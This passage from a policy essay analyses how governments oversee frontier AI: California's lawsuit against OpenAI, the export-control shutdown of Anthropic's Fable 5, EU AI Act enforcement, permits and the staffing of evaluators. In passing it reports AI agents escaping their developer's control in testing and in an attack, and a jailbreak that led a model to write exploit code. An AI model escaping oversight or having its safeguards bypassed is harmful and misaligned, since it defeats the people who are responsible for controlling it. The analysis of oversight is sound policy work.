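Public nuisance is probably the harder claim. The state must show that OpenAI helped create a substantial and unreasonable interference with a public right. When a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against lead paint manufacturers in 2017, it required proof that they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing of the hazard. If the court applies a similar test to AI research, the state will have to show what OpenAI knew before July, and most of that evidence is in OpenAI's own files.

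California has had trouble getting those files. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. It alleges that OpenAI had by then supplied "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Even so, according to Xinhua's summary of the state's account, OpenAI told investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in testing. Its public disclosures covered only 27. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident, so the difference does not prove concealment, but it gives the state a specific discrepancy that OpenAI will have to explain.

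If the case continues, both sides will go through discovery, the stage before trial when each can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The state could ask for the full list of incidents, the monitoring logs and alerts from the weeks before the attack, and drafts of OpenAI's public statements with staff comments. It could also ask how training had rewarded the agents, which METR could not examine. The judge can order OpenAI to comply and penalise it for refusing. The public might still see little of this, because courts often seal trade secrets and the parties could settle before trial.

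Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the incident, its stronger safeguards, and its cooperation with Bonta's office. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) gives some support to his first point, because in it four campaign groups make claims under the same California law against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. But if a developer told the public it had a problem under control, it is no defence that other developers have the same problem. The later improvements matter more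 to whether the court needs to order changes than to whether OpenAI's earlier statements were accurate.

The case is still at its first stage, and the court has not ruled on the allegations. In his 22 November newsletter, relayed in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Bonta repeated the accusations and reported no new step in court.

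California makes its factual allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that a party believes something but does not know it first-hand. In a separate suit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of the company's public statements, and alleges everything else on information and belief. Most governments are in the same position with AI developers, since they know what a company has said but can only infer what it did.

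Litigation on this scale is expensive, but smaller states can share the work. Eight of them, including Idaho, Montana and West Virginia, announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October over other alleged harms. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states filed separately but used the same lawyers, and that their filings share long identical passages.

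### When the developer disputes the government

Developers also take governments to court. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California Attorney General Bonta to block a state law that requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that it was unconstitutional. The company challenged the duty to disclose before any official had used the information to reach a conclusion about its models. A state could meet part of the objection by having developers file the details confidentially, which would still let officials use them to challenge a developer but would prevent outside researchers from doing so.

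A developer needs a different kind of protection once officials have tested its model and reached an unfavourable conclusion. Government testers make mistakes, as UK AISI did in setting up Zero Energy. UK AISI published that error, so anyone, including OpenAI, could judge how much it mattered. Officials might also exaggerate a result to punish a company that has annoyed them.

Before the European Commission fines a developer of a general-purpose model, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The developer can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. In the United States, federal courts can set aside an agency's final decision if it is arbitrary. But a bad result in a voluntary test may not count as a final decision, even if the developer loses customers over it. A developer could therefore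 have weaker legal protection under a voluntary scheme than under a binding one.

Secrecy makes such a challenge harder. If officials tell a developer that its model did badly on the classified US benchmark, the developer may be unable to check whether they tested the right version, marked the answers correctly or set up the software properly, and it may not know what to fix.

British courts face a similar problem when the government relies on secret intelligence. In some of these cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the evidence and challenges it on behalf of the excluded party, but generally cannot discuss it with that party after seeing it. A special advocate for AI tests would need a cleared technical expert, who could read the transcripts, look for marking errors and ask for a second run. The expert would catch many mistakes, but not those that only the developer's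 engineers would recognise, such as a setting that severely impairs their model's performance.

The government could cover some of those by showing the developer transcripts of a few failures, but officials would then have to retire the questions in those transcripts and keep enough unseen ones for the next test.

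## Intervention: making a company change course

A developer can keep selling a model after losing an argument about it, so a government needs the power to intervene. Preferably, it should have a choice of measures, because officials who can only ban a model will hesitate to do so over a modest fault.

| Measure | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The developer explains itself and may offer changes | It can stall |
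| Binding commitments | The developer's own offer becomes enforceable | The offer may be too small |
| Required safeguards | The developer adds, say, a stronger filter | The filter may fail, or block legitimate work |
| Delayed release | The developer fixes the model before the public gets it | Staff can go on using it |
| Restriction | Only some users, places or functions remain | The developer must be able to tell them apart |
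| Withdrawal or recall | Nobody may use the model | Users lose it overnight, and copies may survive |
| Fine | The developer pays | The model stays as it was |

The rows down to withdrawal are in order of increasing severity. Fines are in the last row, outside this order, because officials mainly need them to make refusing the other measures expensive.

### Articles 93 and 101 of the AI Act

The EU has most of these measures in one law. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a developer before the Commission requests anything. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behavior, without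 a finding that they broke the rules. A settlement may save years of litigation. But because accepting an offer ends the matter, the Commission has to understand the model well enough to know whether the offer is adequate.

Without a settlement, the Commission may request that a developer meet the documentation and copyright duties that apply to all general-purpose models, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 93 sets a stricter condition for risk reduction than for withdrawal, the most drastic measure. The Commission can request risk reduction only if its own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU, while a request for withdrawal need only be necessary and appropriate, though a court would probably want strong evidence for it. On a literal reading, the Commission could not yet use the risk-reduction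 power to demand new safeguards from OpenAI or Anthropic over the summer's agent incidents, because it has their documents and written answers but has not evaluated their models.

Article 93 does not mention delaying a release, and the AI Act does not require approval before one, so the Commission will normally be dealing with a model that people already use. Developers also generally have until August 2027 to make models they put on the market before August 2025 comply, according to the law firm WSGR.

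A developer of general-purpose models that refuses to hand over information can be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 101*. The same maximum applies to every offence by these developers, including giving an incomplete answer, and the offence must be intentional or negligent. Christoph puts the maximum for withholding information or denying access to a model at 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million. According to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, those figures apply to misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify high-risk systems, which probably explains the mix-up.

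The mistake matters because the lower figure would give companies a reason to hide evidence. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could refuse to hand over files that proved a serious breach, and risk a fine of €1 billion instead of €3 billion. With the same maximum fine for both, it gains much less by refusing.

A company might still decide that a fine is worth paying. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which would mount up until the company complied, but it expressly grants only the power to fine. Fines are also slow, and a frontier model may be obsolete by the time a case ends. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later.

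### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States has no equivalent of Article 93. When the government wanted a model withdrawn in June 2026, it used export controls.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Export controls had never before restricted access to an AI model, as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

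The legal basis was weak in places. Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

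It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives only answers and the weights stay on the company's servers. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that they don't already cover it.

The government could argue that access may give away part of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. It could also argue that some answers might themselves count as controlled technical information. The second argument is better, but it would more easily justify controlling particular answers than banning a whole model. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce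 lifted the controls a week later, much sooner than courts usually settle such questions.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the public explanation. He said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to either fix the problem or withdraw the model. The letter contained no details. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which revealed a few minor flaws.

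At the end of the month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify vulnerabilities in software, and that in one case it had written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same work to other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried reproduced the exploit. There were at least eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and China's Kimi K2.7.

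Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the test. If the result holds, the Amazon finding is little evidence that Fable is especially dangerous. The result doesn't prove that the safeguards were sound, since a method that unlocks something harmless today might unlock something worse with more work. Anthropic reports that researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic describes their view correctly, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate.

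On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). He lifted the controls four days later, and Fable was available to the public again on 1 July. Under the terms listed in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but refuses more harmless coding requests.

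Those terms include no level of safety that Anthropic, or any other developer, could aim to meet. "If circumstances change" could cover almost anything.

The administration treated OpenAI more mildly. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that such a process should not "become the long-term default". Officially, the arrangement was voluntary, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the executive order that set up voluntary testing that month authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing". Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) nevertheless concluded that the order had created involuntary licensing in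 practice. That seems right, because a competitor had lost its best models overnight two weeks earlier, and OpenAI could not easily treat a request as optional after that.

### Waymo and the use of a permit

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo, Google's sister company, from running driverless cars on freeways. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), several cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It stopped driverless freeway rides across the country but kept carrying passengers on city streets.

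California could act this narrowly because Waymo needs a permit. To get one, a company has to describe the conditions in which its cars can drive themselves, such as road types and weather, and the permit covers those conditions. If the cars handle one of them badly, officials can remove it from the permit.

California's rules for driverless cars list the grounds for suspending a permit and give the company a right to a hearing. In October 2023, the state's motor vehicle department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. The department cited specific grounds, including that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and told the company what it would have to do to apply for reinstatement.

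| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export rules, in a new and disputed use | A permit the company already held |
| Reason given | No details in the order | Described incidents on the road |
| Scope | Every foreign user, and in practice every user | Freeways only |
| Way back | Private negotiation | A procedure in published rules |

Besides giving the state authority, a permit therefore lets the company know in advance which conduct will lead to losing the permit and who will decide. It also requires the company to describe its product to officials before anything goes wrong. Other companies can learn from the decision too. Waymo's competitors know from the order against it that their cars need to recognise closed lanes. After the Fable order, however, other developers could not tell whether it was issued because a jailbreak existed, because Amazon had reported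 one, or because the developer was Anthropic.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, makes a similar comparison with drug regulation. Londoño, who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes approval systems for AI. But he considers the improvised version worse in some respects, because a system created by Congress would at least require officials to publish reasons, allow appeals and stay within set limits.

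The comparison with cars makes permits look a little better than they are, because everyone knows what a freeway is, while the uses of a general-purpose model are harder to separate. For example, finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Anthropic's new filter shows that a developer can restrict one function, but that some harmless work will be blocked too. According to Sacks, the administration did ask for a fix before it imposed the ban. A permit would have given officials a lawful way to insist on that fix.

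### When a halt is worth its cost

Suppose that halting a model for a month would cost its developer and users $200 million and avert a possible $10 billion harm, such as a large cyberattack. The halt is worth its cost if the chance of that harm is above 2 percent, because 2 percent of $10 billion is $200 million.

If officials initially estimate a 1 percent chance that the danger is real, the halt would avert $100 million of harm on average but cost $200 million, so they should not order it. Suppose a test then produces an alarming result that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The odds of danger rise from 1:99 to 5:99, which is a chance of 5 in 104, or about 4.8 percent. The expected harm is now about $480 million, so the halt is worth its cost.

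In this example, a result only slightly more than twice as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't would have been enough. A result equally likely either way would leave the estimate at 1 percent. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon report is close to this case, because at least eight other models can write the same exploit, so seeing Fable write it barely changes the odds that Fable is unusually dangerous.

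Narrower measures need less evidence. If a filter on one function cost $20 million and averted the same harm, it would be worth requiring if the chance of that harm were above 0.2 percent, so officials could require it on their original estimate without any test. This is the best practical argument for having a full range of measures, because officials who can only ban a model must either wait for evidence they may never get or act without it.

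The calculation leaves out several factors, including whether the halt would work. If the halt had only a 40 percent chance of averting the harm, the threshold would rise from 2 to 5 percent, and the same alarming test would no longer justify it. A month's halt may only postpone an attack unless the developer uses the time to fix something. Users may also move to a model with weaker safeguards. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that when Fable became unavailable, automated work stopped partway through and companies rushed to substitute competing models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Security teams that used Fable to repair software also lost access to it.

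The $200 million figure would not include some of the damage that appears later. An article in Lawfare describes a lasting loss of trust among users outside the United States, and notes that the Japanese company Sakana soon advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". European lawmakers made a similar argument for having their own AI.

However, a single figure of $10 billion poorly describes a harm that might kill people or have no upper limit. Officials also have to make up the 1 percent. And halts that are right on average will usually look wrong afterwards. At a 4.8 percent chance of harm, about 20 halts in 21 would stop a model that would have done no harm. Those 20 developers could truthfully complain that their models had been harmless, and an agency without firm legal backing and published reasons would find it hard to order the twenty-first halt.

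### Why nobody can recall released weights

Commerce could make Fable disappear within hours because Anthropic ran it. Users had access to a service, and the service had an off switch.

An order to withdraw an open-weight model, whose weights are published for anyone to download, would bind the developer and the large websites that distribute it, but would not remove existing copies. Each copy is complete and runs without any connection to the developer, and nobody has a list of them. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but the people who hold copies choose whether to install it, and the old version still works.

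*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that safety reviews need a ban on models that fail them, including open-weight models. It quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread worldwide "in minutes", so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers. The article likens his point to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns.

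Both are partly right. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers, so most people use them through a hosting company, which a government can order to stop offering them. Such an order would keep out casual users, but not a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

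Once the weights of these models are published, almost none of the measures in the lower half of the table are available. A government that wants to keep the option of withdrawal has to test the model before then. Testing first may delay the release by a month, but publishing too early can't be undone. Theft of a closed model's weights has the same effect as publication, and it can happen before the release date.

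### Amodei's proposal to block training

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to step in even earlier. In an essay published days before the Commerce letter, he argued that the government should be able to block the deployment of a model that outside assessment found unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein notes that the essay also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, proposes a law that would also let the government block risky training. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

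A power over releases comes too late for some dangers, since the developer's staff may have used the model for months by then. But officials would have less evidence for blocking a training run, because they cannot test a model that doesn't exist yet. They would have to extrapolate from its predecessors, which will rarely be as informative as the alarming test in the example. They could instead pause a run briefly for testing, which is much easier to justify than blocking it on the basis of a guess. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, and evaluators inside the laboratory could test one of those before the run continued.

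Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Capture means companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for example by supporting rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Compulsory assessments and resident evaluators would be easier for Anthropic to absorb than for a start-up. Companies are also already drafting the standards. After the Fable affair, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for jailbreak severity. It would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find. These criteria are sensible, but they would give the Amazon finding a low score. If the government adopted them to decide when to act, it would be using a test written by the companies it regulates.

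The capture argument doesn't fit other parts of the plan well. The 60 to 90 day wait would most hurt whichever developer was ahead, and Anthropic is one of the leaders. A law could also exempt small developers and have officials set the thresholds. The risk of capture is therefore a weak reason to have no law, though it does justify watching who writes the details.

Political misuse is the more serious worry. Londoño had already argued in July that an agency with power over releases would punish companies the government disliked, and the Fable case gives his argument some support. Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months over military use of its models. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington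 made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials mainly wanted to hurt the company and were not very frightened of the model. None of this proves a political motive, and the Amazon report did exist.

But the administration did all this without the kind of law Amodei wants. Without one, officials would still have export controls and private pressure, and no duty to explain themselves. A statute could require an outside assessment before any block, written reasons, an expiry date and quick court review. Those protections would matter even more for training than for releases. Millions of people noticed when Fable disappeared, and the government had to answer questions within days, but no users would complain if officials stopped a training run that nobody outside the company knew about.

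## Staff, money and independence of government evaluators

A government that wants to pause a training run and test an early copy of the model needs staff who can do the testing and are free to report what they find.

### What an evaluating body needs

Skilled staff are usually the scarcest part of a serious evaluation. UK AISI's runs on the Zero Energy range were cheap, but building the range took months. Evaluators have to understand both AI models and the danger they are testing for. Few people know a lot about both nerve agents and how to get the best out of a language model, and AI companies want to hire those who do.

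AI companies can pay more than governments. In June 2026, UK AISI advertised for a director at £100,000 to £162,500 a year, while a frontier developer may pay an experienced researcher several times that, partly in shares. The institute has nevertheless recruited from industry. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, and that its senior scientists and technology chief had between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Recruits are probably drawn partly by the chance to study unreleased models from several competing companies, which no developer can offer.

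Security rules shrink the pool of candidates further. The director must pass vetting, and the advert lists British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some Europeans and Turks as eligible, but not Americans. The nationality rule is understandable for a post that deals with the intelligence agencies, but it excludes many people with relevant experience because most leading developers are American. Testers also need clearance for some of the work, because only someone who may read classified material can compare a model's answers with what the state knows about building a weapon. They also need secure rooms and computers, since a list of prompts that extract weapon instructions is dangerous.

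Evaluators need their own computing power to run open-weight models, fine-tune them and host simulated networks. UK AISI has priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion, but it still usually depends on the developer's servers for closed models.

A body with legal powers also needs lawyers and investigators. When the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies in August, staff had to word each question so that an evasive answer would be clearly incomplete. They now have to read the replies and, if the Commission imposes a fine, defend it in court. UK AISI needs few such people because it cannot compel anyone to answer.

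Finally, an evaluator needs to be sure of next year's money before it can start building a test that will take most of this year. A government can provide that certainty by charging the industry, as the US does with its Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Because the law sets those fees, a company cannot withhold them after an unwelcome inspection, as it could withhold a voluntary payment.

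### The three bodies in December 2026

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 200, more than 100 of them technical (June 2026) | No current figure | More than 125, only some of whom oversee models (2025) |
| Budget | £66 million a year (June 2026), plus £120 million announced in October | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | No comparable figure |
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision, no statute | Commerce Department's decision, no statute | Commission decision of 2024 and the AI Act |
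| Power to compel | None | None | Documents, access and evaluations, backed by fines (since August 2026) |
| Publication | Publishes many results, most recently in December 2026 | Had stopped by August 2026 | No model evaluations published so far |
| Who can dismiss the head | Its department, under civil service rules | The Commerce Department, with no statutory protection for the post | The European Commission, under EU staff rules |

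UK AISI has the best testing record of any government evaluator but no statutory powers, while the body with the strongest powers has yet to publish an evaluation. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked whether UK AISI would get statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered for the government that existing expert regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. A government witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the institute often speaks to one such regulator, Ofcom, which covers communications. But Ofcom's main powers in this area concern online services, so it isn't obvious which regulator would act on a finding that a model can take over a company network.

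Britain's funding lead may soon grow. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the extra £120 million for UK AISI but did not give a period for spending it. The money would nearly triple the institute's annual budget if spent in one year, but would increase it by less than half if spread over four. It is part of a package that also aims to expand domestic AI firms, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

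The American centre's budget is about one-eighth of UK AISI's. UK AISI costs about £330,000 per member of staff, including computing and grants. At that rate and October's exchange rate, $10 million would pay for about 23 people. The House bill that would write the centre into law authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, enough for about 45 people. Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, which would pay for about as many people as UK AISI has. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. The cap seems hard to justify, since the budget already limits hiring and the sponsor doesn't know the right number.

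A small evaluator can draw on a company's staff and resources. For the chemistry benchmark DualChem, officials chose the subject, and the company Scale supplied 600 questions and tested about 30 frontier models on them, according to FedScoop. CAISI could hardly have done this alone with a couple of dozen people. But the benchmark appeared some twenty months after CAISI and Scale announced their partnership. The arrangement also raises a question about independence, because Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. Scale keeps the questions private so that models cannot learn them, and officials who rely on the results need to be sure that Meta's models have not learned them either.

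### How many staff would be enough

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) gives the most systematic staffing estimate. It covers nine audit regimes in other industries, eight of them American and the ninth the EU's regime for large online platforms. For each regime, it estimates how many public employees did audits, divides that number by the industry's revenue, and scales the result to an American generative AI industry worth $25 billion.

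For aviation, for example, the paper starts with two FAA offices that had 5,140 and 1,354 staff. It assumes that each office divided its staff equally among its listed tasks, and on that basis counts 1,822 as auditors. The industry's revenue was about $63 billion, so there were about 29 auditors per billion dollars. The same ratio would give about 720 auditors for AI, which the paper reports as a range.

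| Regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to a $25 billion AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 36 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,822 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 11 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,207 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 8 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 2 | Under 30 |

They left out defence contractors for lack of data on Pentagon staff, and online platforms because the regime that oversees them is European. From the remaining cases, they concluded that a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if advanced AI stays as risky and as concentrated in a few companies as it appeared.

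Some of the numbers are doubtful. The highest comes from dividing 36 people by the market for nuclear cybersecurity, which the researchers put at about $360 million. (Those two inputs would give 2,500 staff, but the paper uses a lower ratio.) Dividing instead by the revenue of the nuclear plants, which is tens of billions of dollars, would have given a few dozen staff. The lowest number counts two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission but omits the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created to inspect audit firms and which has hundreds of staff.

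Revenue is also a poor guide to how much there is to test. If AI revenue quadrupled while the number of frontier developers stayed the same, the aviation ratio would imply a need for about 2,900 auditors instead of 720, though the number of models might hardly have changed. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe their figures as rough first approximations.

They also asked 11 specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profit groups how much work it takes to audit one model. For four demanding kinds of test, including expert red-teaming and studies of how people use the model, the estimate was 10 to 100 person-months each, or 40 to 400 for all four. A body that put ten major models a year through all four would need about 33 to 333 full-time testers. That range is too wide to set a budget with, but it suggests that "hundreds" is plausible and a couple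 of dozen is too few.

The think tank Pour Demain, one of the groups behind November's open letter on verification, recommends at least 160 staff for the EU AI Office by 2030. That is within the range that Stein and colleagues derived from medical devices and well below the one they derived from aviation. It would be a small increase on the office's 2025 staff if it includes people who fund research and promote AI innovation, but a large one if it counts only those who inspect and test models. Even 160 people inspecting and testing models would be fewer than the staff of UK AISI, which employs about 200 people and has no investigations to run.

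A government needs fewer people if it leaves some audits to private firms. Stein and colleagues propose three steps for deciding which. The first is to ask how critical an audit is, meaning how badly outsiders could be hurt, how uncertain the risk is, how much it costs to verify the developer's claims, and how sensitive the information is. If these are high, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. If they are low, the second step is to ask who can do the audit most efficiently, which favours private firms when there are many routine audits. The last step is to match the audit to an auditor with the right independence, skills and access.

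Under this approach, officials would run the AI tests that need access to a model's internals or concern national security, such as the uplift test for chemical weapons. Private firms under public supervision could check whether a company follows its own risk procedures, run standard benchmarks and do much of the security auditing. This division of labour is sensible, but the case studies give it only limited support. They show that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing in critical industries, but they did not measure whether this makes those industries safer.

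### CAISSI and the White House

Enough staff and money will not help if someone can stop the staff from reporting what they find. The clearest current example is CAISSI. In a November 2026 Associated Press report carried by ABC News, two former officials said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The centre had hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also served as acting director since. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

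The administration has explained why it is moving the centre's leaders, but not the silence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited an October article in The Information saying that three senior officials would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leadership needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

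This explanation has some merit. In June, Commerce cut off Fable 5 although, by Anthropic's account, the department's own testers thought highly of the model's safeguards. Testers who could speak directly to the decision-makers might have changed that decision. Some also argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, and it is short of both.

Poor coordination doesn't explain why the reports stopped, because a centre can brief the White House every day and still publish its results. Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, though neither news report gives an example. Outsiders would struggle to detect such interference without published results.

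The dates don't show whether the White House led the centre to stop publishing. The centre stopped before the planned move became public, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it about six months before October, around the time it lost its first director. White House officials may therefore have had a say in the decision, or the centre may have had nobody in charge with the authority to approve a report.

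Informal reporting is worse than an open transfer in one respect, because if the president moved the centre by order, Congress would know whom to question. When staff officially work for one boss but informally answer to another, each boss can say that the other made the decision.

### UK AISI inside a ministry

Britain's testers are at least as close to political power. UK AISI sits in the Cabinet Office, and its *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advert from August 2026, advertises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. She had earlier been the institute's technology chief and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time, after leading a team at OpenAI.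 Ministers get an adviser who understands the evidence, but the same person helps to lead the testers and advises the politicians who would have to act on an awkward result.

Closeness to the centre of government therefore cannot be the main difference between the two bodies. UK AISI has leaders in post, and its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, could write publicly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The June advert described the director and the chief research officer as equal co-leaders, with the latter in charge of the science, so one political appointment would not be enough to control the results. Recruitment follows civil service rules on merit and open competition. According to DSIT, its former department, the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by early 2026. It has also published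 its own mistakes, such as the faulty set-up of Zero Energy.

No law about the institute provides for these practices, so a minister could end them without parliament's consent. The change of name and focus in 2025 showed how easily a minister can alter the institute. The technology secretary announced the change at a conference in Munich and, ten days later, wrote to the chair of the parliamentary committee that scrutinises his department (Kyle, 2025).

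UK AISI also depends on developers for access to their models, and a developer that disliked a report could give the testers less time or an older version for the next test. Only a legal right of access would remove this problem. The institute may also lose staff to these companies, and a tester who hopes to work for OpenAI one day has a reason to be lenient. Rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before joining a developer would reduce this problem but make recruitment harder.

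Britain already has a model for protecting officials whose findings embarrass ministers. The Office for Budget Responsibility produces the official economic forecasts. The Treasury pays for it, but a 2011 law gives it a duty to publish and complete discretion over how it does its work. The government also cannot appoint or dismiss its chair without the consent of a parliamentary committee. A similar law for AI testers could require them to publish a result within, say, 60 days unless a named official certified in writing that publication would endanger security. The testers could still brief ministers privately before publication.

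### States without frontier developers

Most countries have no frontier developer to inspect and no prospect of a £66 million institute, but they can still share the work. The main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In 2025, its members published joint tests of two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The safeguards generally worked somewhat less well outside English. Such tests are a good use of small teams, because a Kenyan tester can judge an answer in Kiswahili better than a larger British team could, and anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission.

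The network has few poor members. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts eleven members and places only Kenya and Singapore in the Global South, and Singapore is rich. Members also have no right to one another's confidential results. A country that relies on American or British testing learns only what those governments choose to share, and they can quickly start sharing less, as CAISSI's silence shows.

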